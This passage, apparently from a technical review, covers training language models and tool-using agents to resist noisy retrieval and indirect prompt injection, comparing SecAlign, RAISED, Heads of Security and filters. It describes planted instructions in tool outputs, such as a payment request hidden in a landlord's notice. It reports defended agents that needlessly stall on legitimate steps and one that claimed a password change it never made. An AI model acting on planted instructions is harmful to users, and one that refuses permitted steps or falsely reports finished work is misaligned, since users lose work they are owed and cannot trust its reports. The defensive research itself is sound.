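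On StrategyQA, the filter raised the score from 62.1 to 65.6 even with top results. These questions require common-sense reasoning, such as whether Arnold Schwarzenegger could deadlift an adult black rhinoceros, and top passages made the untrained model worse at answering them. A filter can discard nearly every passage without lowering the score when the passages don't help answer the question.

Yoran and colleagues examined cases in which the filter gave a low rating to a passage that had led to a correct answer. In about half of them, the filter was wrong and the passage did support the answer. In at least a third of the rest, the answer did not follow from the passage alone, probably because the model had combined the passage with information it learned earlier. A filter that requires full support from the passage will always reject such cases, however accurate it is. Training avoids this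 problem because it rewards the right answer, whatever its source.

### Later tests with ordinary retrieval

Other researchers have since repeated the comparison with several documents in each prompt. In *CL-RAG*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained versions of Llama-3-8B on 6,000 questions with five documents each. For one version, the documents were the top five search results. For another, they were the same kind of results with irrelevant and false documents mixed in at random, an extension of Yoran and colleagues' method.

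With ordinary search results, the version trained without added bad documents gave exactly the right answer to 55.7% of questions, and the version trained with them did so for 55.9%. The scores were 53.5% and 53.9% when one of the five documents was irrelevant, and 53.6% and 54.2% when one was false. Adding bad documents to the training therefore did not lower accuracy on ordinary results, but it helped very little when a document was bad. Ordinary search results already contain many useless passages, so training on them alone may teach a model much of what it would learn from the added documents.

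Misrahi, Chirkova and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Large Language Models for Multi-Domain Retrieval-Augmented-Generation*, found a cost. They trained Llama-3.2-1B on 450,000 general questions with five documents each. In some versions, they replaced the least relevant documents with random ones, called distractors. They used either the short reference answers that come with the questions as targets, or fuller answers that a larger model, Mistral-7B, wrote from the same documents.

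The robustness ratio in the table is the model's score when distractors replace four of the five documents, divided by its score with ordinary search results. Multiplying the ratio by the score with ordinary results gives a rough score with distractors. The other domains are biomedicine, finance and technical support.

| Domain and training | Score with ordinary results | Robustness ratio | Approximate score with distractors |
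|---|---|---|---|
| General: no training | 53% | 0.96 | 51% |
| Short answers | 65% | 0.83 | 54% |
| Short answers, distractors | 61% | 0.94 | 57% |
| Fuller answers | 64% | 0.87 | 56% |
| Fuller answers, distractors | 60% | 0.98 | 59% |
| Other domains: no training | 58% | 0.88 | 51% |
| Short answers | 49% | 0.91 | 45% |
| Short answers, distractors | 48% | 0.98 | 47% |
| Fuller answers | 63% | 0.83 | 52% |
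| Fuller answers, distractors | 61% | 0.94 | 57% |

On general questions, the model with the highest ratio of distractor score to ordinary score did not perform best with ordinary retrieval results. Adding distractors to the short-answer training raised the ratio from 0.83 to 0.94 but lowered the ordinary score by 4 points. The score with distractors rose by only about 3 points, so this training would help overall only if roughly half or more of all prompts were that noisy. A ratio can also be high because the ordinary score is low. The untrained model had a ratio of 0.96 but the lowest scores both with and without distractors.

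The balance of losses and gains was better on the other domains. With fuller answers, training with distractors lost about 2 points and gained about 5, for a break-even share of roughly 29%. The choice of target answers affected scores there much more than the distractors did. Training on short answers lowered the ordinary score from 58% to 49%, while training on fuller answers raised it to 63%.

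It is unclear why distractors lowered accuracy here but not in the experiments of Yoran and colleagues. Misrahi and colleagues replaced real search results, some of which were useful, and this may have given the model less practice at combining several documents. The model was also much smaller, and small models may have more difficulty learning both to combine documents and to ignore distractors. The benefit did not extend reliably to other kinds of noise. With fuller answers, distractor training made the model less robust when the prompt contained 20 search results instead of five.

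### False documents next to true ones

In *ACoRN*, Kim, Jung and Lee (2025) tested false documents on a small model that condenses five search results into a short summary. Llama-3.1-8B then answers the question from the summary. To create a false document, they masked the right answer in a true one and had a language model fill in something else.

Each training example contained at most one altered document, and only when at least two documents had originally contained the right answer. If there were exactly two, each was made false a third of the time, and both stayed true in the remaining third. The target was a summary that GPT-3.5 had written from the true documents alone. Whenever a training example included a false document, the model could therefore still find the right answer in another one.

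With only one sound document, this training had little effect on the share of exactly right answers, which went from 51.7% to 51.9% on Natural Questions and from 74.9% to 74.7% on TriviaQA. With a false document added, the share rose from 47.7% to 49.1% on Natural Questions and from 68.8% to 70.2% on TriviaQA. On PopQA, which asks about less famous people and things, the training helped more with the sound document alone (1.9 points) than with the false one added (0.3 points).

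These results fit the argument that a model can learn caution with little loss of performance on clean inputs when the disagreement between documents is visible. The small gains fit it too, since a small summarizer given one true and one false document has few stored facts to help it identify the true one. The summarizer may have relied partly on clumsy wording where the replacement did not suit the sentence, a clue that a skilled forger would avoid.

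### Document order and relevance scores

A search engine gives each document a relevance score, which the model normally never sees. Mo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *OpenDecoder*, feed these scores into the model's attention, the mechanism that sets how much each word influences the others:

$$\text{attention} = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{S \cdot QK^\top}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

Here $QK^\top/\sqrt{d}$ is the usual measure of how well two words match, $V$ holds the information passed on, and $S$ contains the document scores, scaled so that the highest is 1. Mo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on shuffled lists of ten documents: the five best results, three weaker ones and two irrelevant ones.

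The full method beat plain fine-tuning on all five question sets, even with ordinary search results, where the average score rose from 29.7 to 34.9. The average rose from 30.0 to 34.2 with noisy lists and from 22.8 to 27.7 with only irrelevant documents. But little of the gain came from including bad documents in the training lists. On the noisy lists, shuffling the documents in training raised the average from 30.1 to 33.7, and adding weaker and irrelevant ones raised it only to 34.2. Without shuffling, a model can learn to rely on whichever document comes first.

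Relevance scores can identify irrelevant documents with little computation, but they don't protect against false ones. A false document that answers the question directly would probably score high, and the method would then give it more influence.

### The share of bad context

The experiments so far used one or two levels of noise. In *Context Engineering for Trustworthiness*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) varied the share of bad context from 0% to 95% in five-point steps by replacing 0 to 19 of 20 text segments. The bad segments contained fake news, false facts, hate speech or private information. GPT-4o graded each answer on how well it matched a reference answer and how free it was of the bad material, and the score is the average of the two grades.

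For the untrained Qwen2-1.5B, the first bad segment lowered the score by 12.2 points, from 74.1 to 61.9. The next 18 together lowered it by 14.1 more. Wang, Liu and colleagues describe this pattern with a formula adapted from the Rescorla–Wagner model, a theory of how animals learn to associate events:

$$\Delta V_i \approx k\,(1-V_i).$$

$V_i$ is the probability that the model bases its answer on context of type $i$, $\Delta V_i$ is the change from adding one more segment of that type, and $k$ is a constant fitted to the model. If $k$ is 0.2, for example, a new segment raises $V_i$ by 20 percentage points when $V_i$ is 0, but by only 4 when $V_i$ is already 80%. A test that used only heavily contaminated contexts would not show how much harm a single bad document can do.

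The first round of fine-tuning used prompts with three good segments and two bad ones. This worked well when the test prompts had the same mixture. On fake news, Qwen2-1.5B's average grade rose from 57 to 76. When the share of bad segments differed, performance dropped sharply, and at some shares the fine-tuned models did worse than the original ones. The theory of mismatched shares predicts such a loss, but the test prompts were also four times as long as the training prompts, which may explain part of it.

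Training on equal numbers of examples at every share from 0% to 95% restored the performance, but training on only a few shares did not. Wang, Liu and colleagues warn that even the full range may not be enough in real use, where the shares are unknown and may be very uneven.

RW-Steering makes the model judge each segment before it answers. The training target is a list of the segments to distrust followed by the right answer, so the model learns both together. The training data also includes examples with up to three bad segments in different positions and in prompts of different lengths. The table gives Qwen2-1.5B's scores at some of the 20 shares. Before the model answers, the filter removes the segments that the model labels as bad.

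| Share of bad segments | Untrained | Filter | RW-Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 74.1 | 74.9 | 77.6 |
| 5% | 61.9 | 72.7 | 76.4 |
| 20% | 57.1 | 59.9 | 76.1 |
| 50% | 55.2 | 61.2 | 75.5 |
| 95% | 47.8 | 55.5 | 76.2 |

When the input had no bad segments, RW-Steering raised the scores of all three models tested, by 3.5 points for Qwen2, 2.9 for Phi-2 and 0.7 for Llama-3.2. Some of this gain may just come from practice at writing answers like the reference ones. The table has no model trained only on good segments, which would be needed to check this.

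The nearly flat scores suggest that the model learned to recognize bad segments individually, which works whatever share of the segments is bad. At 95%, a model that counted sources would follow the 19 bad segments over the single good one. But much of the bad material was easy to recognize. Hate speech and private details stand out by their wording, and many of the false facts contradict well-known ones, such as a claim that the French actress Danielle Darrieux's first language was English. Wang, Liu and colleagues report that RW-Steering still performed poorly on documents with subtle factual errors, which most resemble true ones.

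Models taught to label segments in a separate stage before the fine-tuning became better at spotting bad segments but often used them anyway.

### Trusting documents or trusting memory

Training can also make a model trust documents too much. Wang, Zhang and colleagues trained one version of Llama-3-8B on examples that always included a document containing the right answer. When the test included a false document, this version's accuracy fell by 2.7 points, from 50.9% to 48.3%. The untrained model lost 1.6 points, and the version trained on ordinary search results lost 2.0. The differences are small, but the 2.7-point loss was the largest of any method they compared.

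Yoran and colleagues found a similar effect on 2WikiMQA when they trained a model on top results only. With random passages, that model scored 37.5, while the model trained without passages scored 40.4. Worked examples in a prompt can have the same effect without any training. When the examples for the untrained model all contained top results, its score with random passages fell from 27.0 to 13.7.

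RAAT, an adversarial training method that pairs a document containing the right answer with a bad one in every example, had the worst result in the comparison by Wang, Zhang and colleagues. With ordinary search results, it scored 41.0%, nearly 5 points below the untrained model. They attribute this to the training prompts, which always included a document with the right answer, while real searches sometimes return none. A model trained this way has not learned what to do when the answer is missing. So even training aimed at robustness can lower accuracy if its prompts differ too much from real ones.

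Training on false documents can push a model to rely on its own memory. *RbFT* (2025) describes making false documents by inventing a wrong answer and rewriting the search results to support it. If every document in a prompt supports the wrong answer but the training target is the right one, the model can get the right answer only from memory. Enough such examples would teach it to overrule documents that contradict its memory.

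In the tests by Mo and colleagues, this method did not lower accuracy with ordinary search results. It averaged 34.2, compared with 29.7 for plain fine-tuning. But those tests are weak evidence of whether a model accepts corrections. Their questions mostly have long-settled answers, so a document is more likely to supply an answer the model lacks than to contradict one it would give confidently.

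A better test would use facts that have changed since the model's original training, such as a company's new chief executive, and count how often the model accepts a true document over its outdated memory. None of these retrieval studies reports such a test. The nearest evidence comes from Ma and colleagues, who found that training a model to resist users' baseless objections can also make it reject correct notes, though this may not apply to training on false documents.

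### When noise training is free

Each figure in the table is the change, in points, from adding bad documents to training. The first three rows are averages over all the question sets in the study.

| Study | Bad documents added to training | Ordinary or sound documents | Irrelevant documents | One false document added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yoran and colleagues | Low-ranked and random | +0.2 | +3.2 | – |
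| Wang, Zhang and colleagues | Irrelevant and false | +0.2 | +0.4 | +0.5 |
| Kim and colleagues | False, next to a true one | +0.7 | +0.5 | +1.0 |
| Misrahi and colleagues, general questions, short answers | Random | −4 | +3 | – |
| Misrahi and colleagues, other domains, fuller answers | Random | −2 | +5 | – |

Training with irrelevant documents usually causes little or no loss of performance on clean inputs, provided that good documents remain common in the training prompts. The losses in the study by Misrahi and colleagues suggest that this is not guaranteed, at least for a model with only a billion parameters. Such losses are avoidable in principle, because a model can recognize irrelevant documents by reading them.

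Training on false documents also seems to reduce performance on clean inputs only slightly when a true document stays in the prompt. The gains are small too, so this training alone is unlikely to give much protection against deliberate forgeries. The model needs further evidence, such as a record of which sources have been reliable.

Training on a lone false document that contradicts the model's memory is the most likely to reduce accuracy on clean inputs. The harm depends on how often the model's memory is wrong in real use. For settled facts that the model knows well, it loses little by trusting its memory. For news, prices or a company's internal records, the whole purpose of retrieval is often to correct the model's memory, and the same training could make the system worse than it would be without that training.

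All of these models have 13 billion parameters or fewer, and most date from 2023 or 2024. *On the Diminishing Returns of Complex Robust RAG Training* (2025) argues that elaborate noise training matters less as models get stronger. If so, a current large model would probably show smaller gains and losses with irrelevant documents than those in the table.

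## Training agents to ignore instructions planted in tool outputs

A retrieved passage provides evidence for an answer, but an agent also reads instructions, some of which it must follow to do its task. In AgentDojo, a widely used set of agent tasks in banking, travel, messaging and office work, one user asks the agent to read a file of notices from a landlord and adjust the rent payment accordingly. If an attacker added a line to the file requesting a payment to another account, the model would receive both the real notice and the attack through the same tool.

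An agent should follow instructions in tool outputs only where the user's request covers the action, which takes judgment. A simpler rule is to treat tool outputs as information and never follow instructions in them. If every such instruction in the training data is an attack, the simpler rule is always correct during training, so nothing discourages the agent from learning it. Chat models learned to reject valid corrections from one-sided examples in much the same way.

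### SecAlign and its losses on a larger model

SecAlign, a leading open method, gives untrusted text its own message type, so that the model can tell where it begins and ends. It then uses direct preference optimization (DPO) to teach the model to ignore instructions in that text. *Meta-SecAlign* (Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the user asks for the recipe of a named dish and the untrusted text reads "Omelette. What are the origins of yoga?" The model is trained to prefer giving an omelette recipe to answering the question about yoga. The training examples come from a general collection of instructions and contain no tool calls, so the method relies on the model generalizing what it learns to agent tasks.

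In early tests, SecAlign barely reduced performance on clean inputs. But when Chen and colleagues applied it to Llama-3.3-70B, the share of AgentDojo tasks the model completed with no attack present fell from 59.8% to 6.2%. On WASP, a test of web navigation, the share fell from 62.2% to 45.9%. The model's score on a broad knowledge exam fell by only half a point, so a developer who relied on such exams would have missed the damage. The attack success rate on AgentDojo dropped from 14.7% to zero, but an agent that completes so few of its own tasks is also less able to carry out an attacker's.

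They traced the losses to two faults in the training examples. One was that SecAlign had always put the planted instruction at the end of the data, so the model learned to ignore whatever instruction came last. In AgentDojo, the user's request comes after several instructions in the system message, so the model ignored the request and returned an empty reply. They fixed this by putting about half of the planted instructions at the beginning of the data.

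The other fault was that the target answers came from an older OpenAI model, text-davinci-003, so training on them shifted Llama toward that model's style. In the new version, Meta-SecAlign, the undefended Llama generates both the preferred answer, from the clean prompt, and the rejected answer, from the planted instruction alone. The table shows benign utility on AgentDojo with each combination.

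| Author of the target answers | Planted instruction always last | Planted instruction first or last |
|---|---|---|
| Older OpenAI model | 6.2% | 15.5% |
| Llama-3.3-70B itself | 15.5% | 84.5% |

Neither remedy helps much alone, since either fault is enough to break the agent. Training on better answers from another model worked less well than training on the model's own. When Llama was trained with varied positions and GPT-5's answers, its benign utility was 57.7% and attacks succeeded 7.7% of the time, compared with 1.9% when it was trained on its own answers.

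Training raised the Llama model's benign utility from 59.8% to 84.5%, but this is no reason to expect a similar gain elsewhere. The undefended Llama often produced no usable tool call or repeated calls in a loop. The training happened to fix both problems, and Chen and colleagues could not determine why. Results from three other models are a better guide to how the training affects performance on clean inputs. Benign utility fell from 43.3% to 42.3% on Qwen3-4B, from 89.7% to 87.6% on Qwen3.6-27B and from 56.7% to 54.6% on Llama 4 Scout, while attack success fell to between 0.7% and 2.2%.

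The training also improved performance on one harmless task, paraphrasing commands. When a user asked it to paraphrase a command, the undefended 70-billion-parameter Llama often carried out the command instead, and it paraphrased correctly only 19.8% of the time. The defended version paraphrased correctly 78.9% of the time.

### Trusted instructions that the defended model ignores

In *Heads of Security*, Shilov, Yang and colleagues (2026) found damage that these benchmarks had missed. They tested the released 70-billion-parameter model from Chen and colleagues, whose recipe later researchers call SecAlign++. The model matched the original Llama when the prompt contained only a question, but when worked examples came first, it often answered one of them instead, even though all the text in the prompt was trusted. Accuracy on school arithmetic with one example fell from 93.7% to 2.0%, and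 on a broad exam with five examples from 82.8% to 28.4%.

The size of this loss is uncertain. On a harder exam, also with five examples, Shilov and colleagues measured 16.1% for the defended model, whereas Chen and colleagues had reported 67.6%. Their figures for the undefended Llama also differ, at 56.3% and 67.7% respectively, so the two teams must have formatted the prompts or scored the answers differently.

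The defended model also did worse in conversations. Shilov and colleagues built 100 three-turn conversations, with a separate task in each turn and untrusted data in one of them. The original Llama completed 97% to 100% of the tasks at every turn. When the untrusted data came in the second turn, the defended model completed 43% of that turn's tasks. When it came in the first turn, the model completed 71% of the tasks in the second turn and 82% in the third, although those turns contained nothing untrusted. In one conversation, the model wrote a recipe for pad thai and then went back to it when the user asked why it is a bad idea to give a mouse a cookie.

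The likely cause is that the training examples all had a single turn and a single trusted instruction. Yet the examples did not force the damage, because Heads of Security, the alternative that Shilov and colleagues propose, uses the same preference data and mostly avoids it. It leaves the model's weights alone and learns how much each attention head should read from trusted and untrusted text. If a head gives token $j$ the attention weight $a_j$, the new weight is

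$$\tilde a_j = \frac{a_j\,\sigma(g_j)}{\sum_k a_k\,\sigma(g_k)},$$

where $\sigma(g_j)$ lies between 0 and 1 and depends only on the head and on the kinds of text involved. Suppose untrusted text gets half of a head's attention, and the head learns a factor of 0.1 for it and 1 for everything else. The untrusted share then falls to 9%. When all the text is of one kind, the factors cancel and the head works as before.

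For the large Llama, this means training 46,080 parameters, compared with 349 million for SecAlign++. The defended model stayed within 1.5 points of the original on every exam, with or without worked examples, and stayed close to 100% in the conversations.

But Heads of Security lowered benign utility from 33.7% to 18.3% on AgentDyn, a benchmark of shopping, GitHub and everyday tasks in which tool outputs can contain instructions that the agent needs to follow. SecAlign++ raised it to 41.7%. A plausible reason for the drop is that Heads of Security enforces a strict boundary, under which the agent may use untrusted text as information but never follow instructions in it. Shilov and colleagues acknowledge that this boundary suits only tasks where outside text is purely data.

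### Tasks left unfinished

Dhouib and colleagues looked at how defended agents fail on such tasks. In the password change described at the start, the original model was Gemma-4-12B, an open model from Google. One defended version stopped to ask the user for the verification code. Another, defended with supervised fine-tuning, never read the code but reported that it had changed the password. This is arguably worse, since the user has no reason to check.

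In a similar task, an agent has to open a course for enrollment, and the tool returns a message that someone must first publish the syllabus. The original model publishes it and opens the course, while both defended versions ask the user about it. The version trained with supervised fine-tuning left all seven tasks of this kind unfinished, and the SecAlign++ version left four. On Nemotron-3-Nano-30B, an open model from Nvidia, the fine-tuned version left all four tasks unfinished and the SecAlign++ version left two.

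Dhouib and colleagues chose these cases to illustrate the failure, and the original model completes all of them, so the counts don't show how common the failure is. Benchmark results suggest that it matters more widely. Across five ordinary tool-use benchmarks, SecAlign++ lowered Gemma's score on only one, by one point, and raised it by 10 points on a set of office tasks, so Gemma evidently had not become worse at using tools in general. Gemma's large losses were on AgentDojo and AgentDyn, which do contain steps that the agent learns of only from a tool.

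### Output drift under three training objectives

Defensive training can also change answers that involve no tools at all. Dhouib and colleagues trained Gemma on 5,000 agent episodes with planted instructions, using supervised fine-tuning, DPO or self-distillation. The episodes, the positions of the planted text and the number of training steps were identical. They then measured each version's output drift on the original model's answers to 500 ordinary questions, all of which it had answered correctly:

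$$\text{drift} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal H|}\sum_{h\in\mathcal H}\sum_v p_0(v\mid h)\,\log\frac{p_0(v\mid h)}{p_\theta(v\mid h)}.$$

Here $p_0$ is the original model, $p_\theta$ is the trained model, $v$ is a possible next token, and $\mathcal H$ is the set of all positions in the answers. Drift is zero if the two models assign identical probabilities.

| Objective | Drift after 5,000 episodes | Drift after 10,000 episodes |
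|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.044 | 0.061 |
| DPO | 0.029 | 0.037 |
| Self-distillation | 0.0010 | 0.0016 |

A drift of 0.044 means that the trained model gives the original model's tokens about 4% less probability, on a geometric average. The self-distilled model gives them 0.1% less, and its most likely next token matched the original's in 99.3% of positions. The relative difference is large, but it is unclear whether a 4% reduction per token is enough to spoil an answer, and Dhouib and colleagues do not claim that drift causes the loss of utility.

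### How RAISED trains an agent

RAISED extends consistency training to agents that use tools over many steps. First, the model being defended writes its own practice tasks, each with working tools and a program that checks for success. RAISED steers it toward tasks where a tool output reveals a necessary step, such as a correction after a failed action. In some tasks, the legitimate guidance is written to sound like an attack, so the model can't learn to reject text by its tone. The model then attempts each task, and RAISED keeps only the solutions that pass the check. Finally, the model writes instructions to plant in the tool outputs, without seeing the user's request.

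Self-distillation on these episodes then works as described at the start. With $q_i$ for the frozen copy's probabilities at position $i$ of the clean episode, and $h_i$ and $\tilde h_i$ for the clean and attacked histories, which the trainable model sees about equally often, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\sum_i D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q_i \,\|\, p_\theta(\cdot\mid h_i')\big),\qquad h_i'\in\{h_i,\tilde h_i\}.$$

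$D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the comparison from the drift formula, applied to one position. Suppose the frozen copy assigns 90% to reading the inbox and 10% to asking the user. If the trainable model assigns 60% to reading the inbox, 10% to asking and 30% to the attacker's action on a prompt containing an attack, the loss is 0.36. If it assigns 50% each to reading and asking on a clean prompt, the loss is 0.37. The loss therefore penalizes excessive caution on a clean prompt about as much as a strong pull toward the attacker's goal, whereas SecAlign's preference pairs contain no clean prompts on which to penalize such caution.

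RAISED also preserves the original model's mistakes. If the frozen copy picks the wrong tool on the clean prompt, the trainable model learns to pick it too.

### Results on three models

Dhouib and colleagues trained SecAlign++ and RAISED three times each on Gemma, Nemotron and the stronger Qwen3.8-27B. Each table cell lists benign utility, utility under attack and attack success rate, in that order.

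| Model and training | AgentDojo | AgentDyn |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma, undefended | 84.5% / 64.0% / 39.5% | 61.7% / 55.5% / 53.4% |
| SecAlign++ | 77.3% / 74.8% / 1.1% | 45.6% / 46.2% / 1.0% |
| RAISED | 83.5% / 80.5% / 1.0% | 60.0% / 55.5% / 1.6% |
| Nemotron, undefended | 48.5% / 39.9% / 11.7% | 25.0% / 19.6% / 17.6% |
| SecAlign++ | 50.2% / 47.7% / 4.0% | 22.2% / 20.7% / 7.8% |
| RAISED | 50.2% / 46.4% / 0.5% | 25.0% / 25.4% / 1.9% |
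| Qwen, undefended | 88.7% / 80.0% / 5.8% | 66.7% / 64.8% / 4.2% |
| SecAlign++ | 88.7% / 84.2% / 1.9% | 70.0% / 67.0% / 1.5% |
| RAISED | 87.3% / 84.1% / 0.9% | 68.3% / 65.1% / 0.1% |

On Gemma, SecAlign++ and RAISED stop attacks about equally well, but SecAlign++ lowers benign utility on AgentDojo by 7.2 points, while RAISED lowers it by 1.0, about the size of the variation between training runs. SecAlign++ increases utility under attack by 10.8 points, so by the break-even formula it improves average utility only if more than 7.2/18.0, or 40%, of episodes contain attacks. RAISED increases utility under attack by 16.5 points, so its break-even share is 1.0/17.5, or about 6%.

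On AgentDyn, SecAlign++ completes fewer tasks with or without an attack, so completed tasks alone can't justify it, however common attacks are. RAISED doesn't raise utility under attack there either. Both help by preventing harm. If each successful attack counts as one extra failed task, SecAlign++ breaks even when 27% of episodes contain an attack, and RAISED when 3% do. Both thresholds are lower if a hijacking is worse than a failed task, as it usually is.

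Results on Nemotron were mixed. Both methods slightly raised benign utility on AgentDojo, and SecAlign++ completed a few more tasks under attack than RAISED but let through more attacks. On AgentDyn, only SecAlign++ lowered benign utility, by 2.8 points. RAISED lowered Nemotron's score on one conversational tool-use test from 46.2% to 42.7%, about as much as SecAlign++ did, but raised its score on another from 30.0% to 32.8%. On Qwen, SecAlign++ did not measurably lower benign utility on either benchmark, while RAISED lowered it by 1.4 points on AgentDojo, so the advantage RAISED had on Gemma does not hold across models.

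Longer training can also reduce a model's utility. Dhouib and colleagues stopped SecAlign++ training early to avoid this. When they trained Nemotron for twice as many steps, attack success on AgentDojo fell from 4.0% to 0.7%, but the score on a test of short Python programs fell from 64.6% to 13.4%. The model trained with RAISED scored 66.2% on that test, close to the original model's 67.8%.

### The effect of better practice tasks

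SecAlign++ trains on single-turn instructions and RAISED on agent episodes, so the difference in their results could come from the data as much as from the objective. To separate the two effects, Dhouib and colleagues trained Gemma on either Glaive, an existing collection of tool-use conversations, or the model's own practice tasks. Attacks succeeded at most 2.3% of the time against every trained version.

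| Training data | Objective | Benign utility, AgentDojo | Benign utility, AgentDyn |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (undefended) | – | 84.5% | 61.7% |
| Glaive | Supervised fine-tuning | 73.2% | 17.5% |
| Glaive | DPO | 79.1% | 48.6% |
| Glaive | Self-distillation | 80.1% | 55.5% |
| Own tasks | DPO | 82.2% | 55.6% |
| Own tasks | Self-distillation (RAISED) | 83.5% | 60.0% |

Supervised fine-tuning did by far the most damage and had the largest drift. For DPO and self-distillation, the training data mattered at least as much as the objective. DPO on the model's own tasks did better on AgentDojo than self-distillation on Glaive, and equally well on AgentDyn.

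The tasks helped mainly because they contained legitimate guidance, which taught the model to follow good instructions in tool outputs. When Dhouib and colleagues let the model write tasks without steering it toward such cases, benign utility with self-distillation fell to 80.8% and 56.7%, little better than with Glaive. This agrees with the results on valid corrections, where balanced examples removed most of the damage.

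### Google's experience with Gemini

Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, report that adversarial training need not make a large commercial model worse. They added conversations containing prompt injections to Gemini 2.5's training data. To produce the target answers, they gave the model a warning about private data and kept the responses that did the user's task and ignored the attack. As in Meta-SecAlign, this kept the targets close to the model's own way of writing.

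Google has published little evidence on how training Gemini to ignore planted instructions affects its performance on clean inputs. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 1392 on a public leaderboard where people compare chatbot answers, about level with other top models of the time. The score shows that the training did not ruin the model, but not how the model would have scored without it. A chat leaderboard also would not reveal whether an agent fails to carry out a legitimate step because an email mentions it. Google could presumably compare versions internally, and it kept the data in Gemini's training mixture, which is some evidence that any loss was tolerable.

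### The clean cost of prompts and filters

Developers can also defend an agent without training it, but these defenses also reduce performance on clean inputs. One approach repeats the user's task after every tool output. Another puts markers around tool outputs and tells the model not to follow instructions inside them. Filters remove suspicious text before the agent reads it. *CausalArmor* (Kim, Parmar and colleagues, 2026) tested several of these defenses on Gemini 3 Pro with DoomArena, a benchmark of retail tasks in which the attacker adapts to the conversation. The Gemma and Qwen results are from Dhouib and colleagues.

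| Defense | Model and benchmark | Benign utility | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated task | Gemma, AgentDojo | 84.5% → 83.5% | 39.5% → 34.1% |
| Marked outputs | Gemma, AgentDojo | 84.5% → 80.4% | 39.5% → 43.9% |
| Marked outputs | Qwen, AgentDojo | 88.7% → 89.7% | 5.8% → 0.9% |
| Filter (PromptGuard 2) | Gemma, AgentDojo | 84.5% → 84.5% | 39.5% → 16.1% |
| Repeated task | Gemini 3 Pro, DoomArena | 73.6% → 65.0% | 88.9% → 72.7% |
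| Filter (PiGuard) | Gemini 3 Pro, DoomArena | 73.6% → 55.1% | 88.9% → 5.6% |
| Selective cleaning (CausalArmor) | Gemini 3 Pro, DoomArena | 73.6% → 71.0% | 88.9% → 3.7% |

Prompts gave Gemma almost no protection, and one of them, repeating the task, cut its score on a benchmark of multi-turn function calls from 57.0% to 33.0%. This was probably because the reminder kept restating the first request after the user had moved on. On AgentDojo, though, markers worked as well for Qwen as RAISED did and required no training, so a developer with a strong model should try markers before training.

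Stronger wording can do more damage to performance on clean inputs. Shi and colleagues tested an early version of Gemini 1.5 Flash with an explanation of prompt injection and one example placed after the retrieved email. Attack success fell from 98.4% to 19.8%, but the quality score for summaries of harmless emails also fell, from 0.29 to 0.12.

How much a filter lowers utility depends on how often it misfires and how much it removes. PromptGuard 2 left Gemma's benign utility unchanged, but it deletes the whole tool output when it detects an attack, and utility under attack fell from 64.0% to 42.9%. PiGuard lowered Gemini 3 Pro's benign utility by 18 points. CausalArmor intervenes only when the agent is about to take a sensitive action and a tool output influenced that choice more than the user's request did. It then rewrites the output to remove instructions and keep facts. CausalArmor lowered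 benign utility by 2.6 points and made the agent 38% slower.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Defending Against Prompt Injection With a Few DefensiveTokens*, propose a trained defense that developers can choose not to use. They keep the model fixed and train five artificial tokens that a developer puts before the prompt. Without the tokens, the model is exactly the original, so its performance on clean inputs is unchanged. With them, average attack success across four models of 7 or 8 billion parameters fell from 80% to 4% on a set of 9,100 text tasks. The models' average win rate against a GPT-4 reference fell from 29.8% to 29.7%, compared with 28.7% for SecAlign.

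Such a switch suits an application that handles untrusted text only sometimes. An email or browsing agent reads untrusted text in nearly every task, so it would have to keep the defense on. Their tests of clean performance also don't cover tool use, where SecAlign's large losses appeared.

### Attackers who adapt

All of the RAISED results come from static attacks, written without reference to the defended model. An adaptive attacker tries many versions, keeps what works on that model, and can succeed far more often. On 1,799 prompts designed against Gemini 2.0, attack success fell from 92% on that model to 18% on Gemini 2.5. When Shi and colleagues adapted their attacks to Gemini 2.5, the strongest succeeded in 53.6% of email cases and 94.6% of calendar cases.

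Two defenses that score similarly against static attacks can differ greatly in strength. Shilov and colleagues found that a standard set of static attacks succeeded 5% of the time against SecAlign++ on the large Llama and never against Heads of Security. Against an adaptive attacker, the rates were 82% and 1%. Heads of Security, the stronger defense, was also the one that lost 15 points of benign utility on AgentDyn. On GPT-OSS-20B, Heads of Security was again much harder to attack but matched SecAlign++ on AgentDyn, so a stronger defense doesn't always lose more utility on clean inputs.

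Dhouib and colleagues tried an adaptive attack, but against most models and defenses it succeeded too rarely to improve, and they rightly don't count that as robustness. On Gemma, RAISED and SecAlign++ both stop about 99% of fixed attacks, but they may not be equally robust to adaptive ones. If RAISED is weaker against those, its small performance loss on clean inputs might partly reflect weaker protection. Strengthening it, perhaps with a method like SecOPD that targets adaptive attacks, could then increase that loss.

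## How the training objective and target answers change harmless behavior

SecAlign damaged Llama-3.3-70B partly because an older OpenAI model had written the target answers used in training. Training a model on answers it would not have written itself can change its behavior on every kind of input, even if all the answers are correct, so this part of the damage has nothing to do with distrust.

The loss in supervised fine-tuning shows why. If the target answers follow a probability distribution $q$ and the model assigns probabilities $p_\theta$, the average loss on a prompt $x$ is

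$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim q}\big[-\log p_\theta(y\mid x)\big] = H(q) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q \,\|\, p_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\big).$$

$H(q)$ measures how varied the target answers are and does not depend on the model, so training can reduce only the other term, the gap between the two distributions. Suppose the prompt contains a user's false belief. If the targets are the model's own answers to the same question without that belief, the gap is only the belief's effect on the model's answers. If the targets come from an older model, the gap also includes every difference in style and knowledge between the two models, and training reduces those differences too.

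### Fresh and stale answers

*Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) tested how much the training objective and target answers matter on four of Google's open Gemma models and on Gemini 2.5 Flash. The researchers paired each clean prompt with a wrapped prompt, the same request with a misleading cue added, such as a user's preference for a wrong answer.

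They compared two forms of consistency training. In output consistency, the model answers the clean prompt before training starts, and supervised fine-tuning then teaches it to give the same answer to the wrapped prompt. Activation consistency uses no target answers. It trains the network's internal activations $h$ on the wrapped prompt to match those of the original model on the clean one:

$$\mathbb{E}_{t,l}\,\big\| h_{\theta,t,l}(\text{wrapped}) - h_{0,t,l}(\text{clean}) \big\|^2,$$

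where $l$ is the layer and $t$ runs over the text with which both prompts end.

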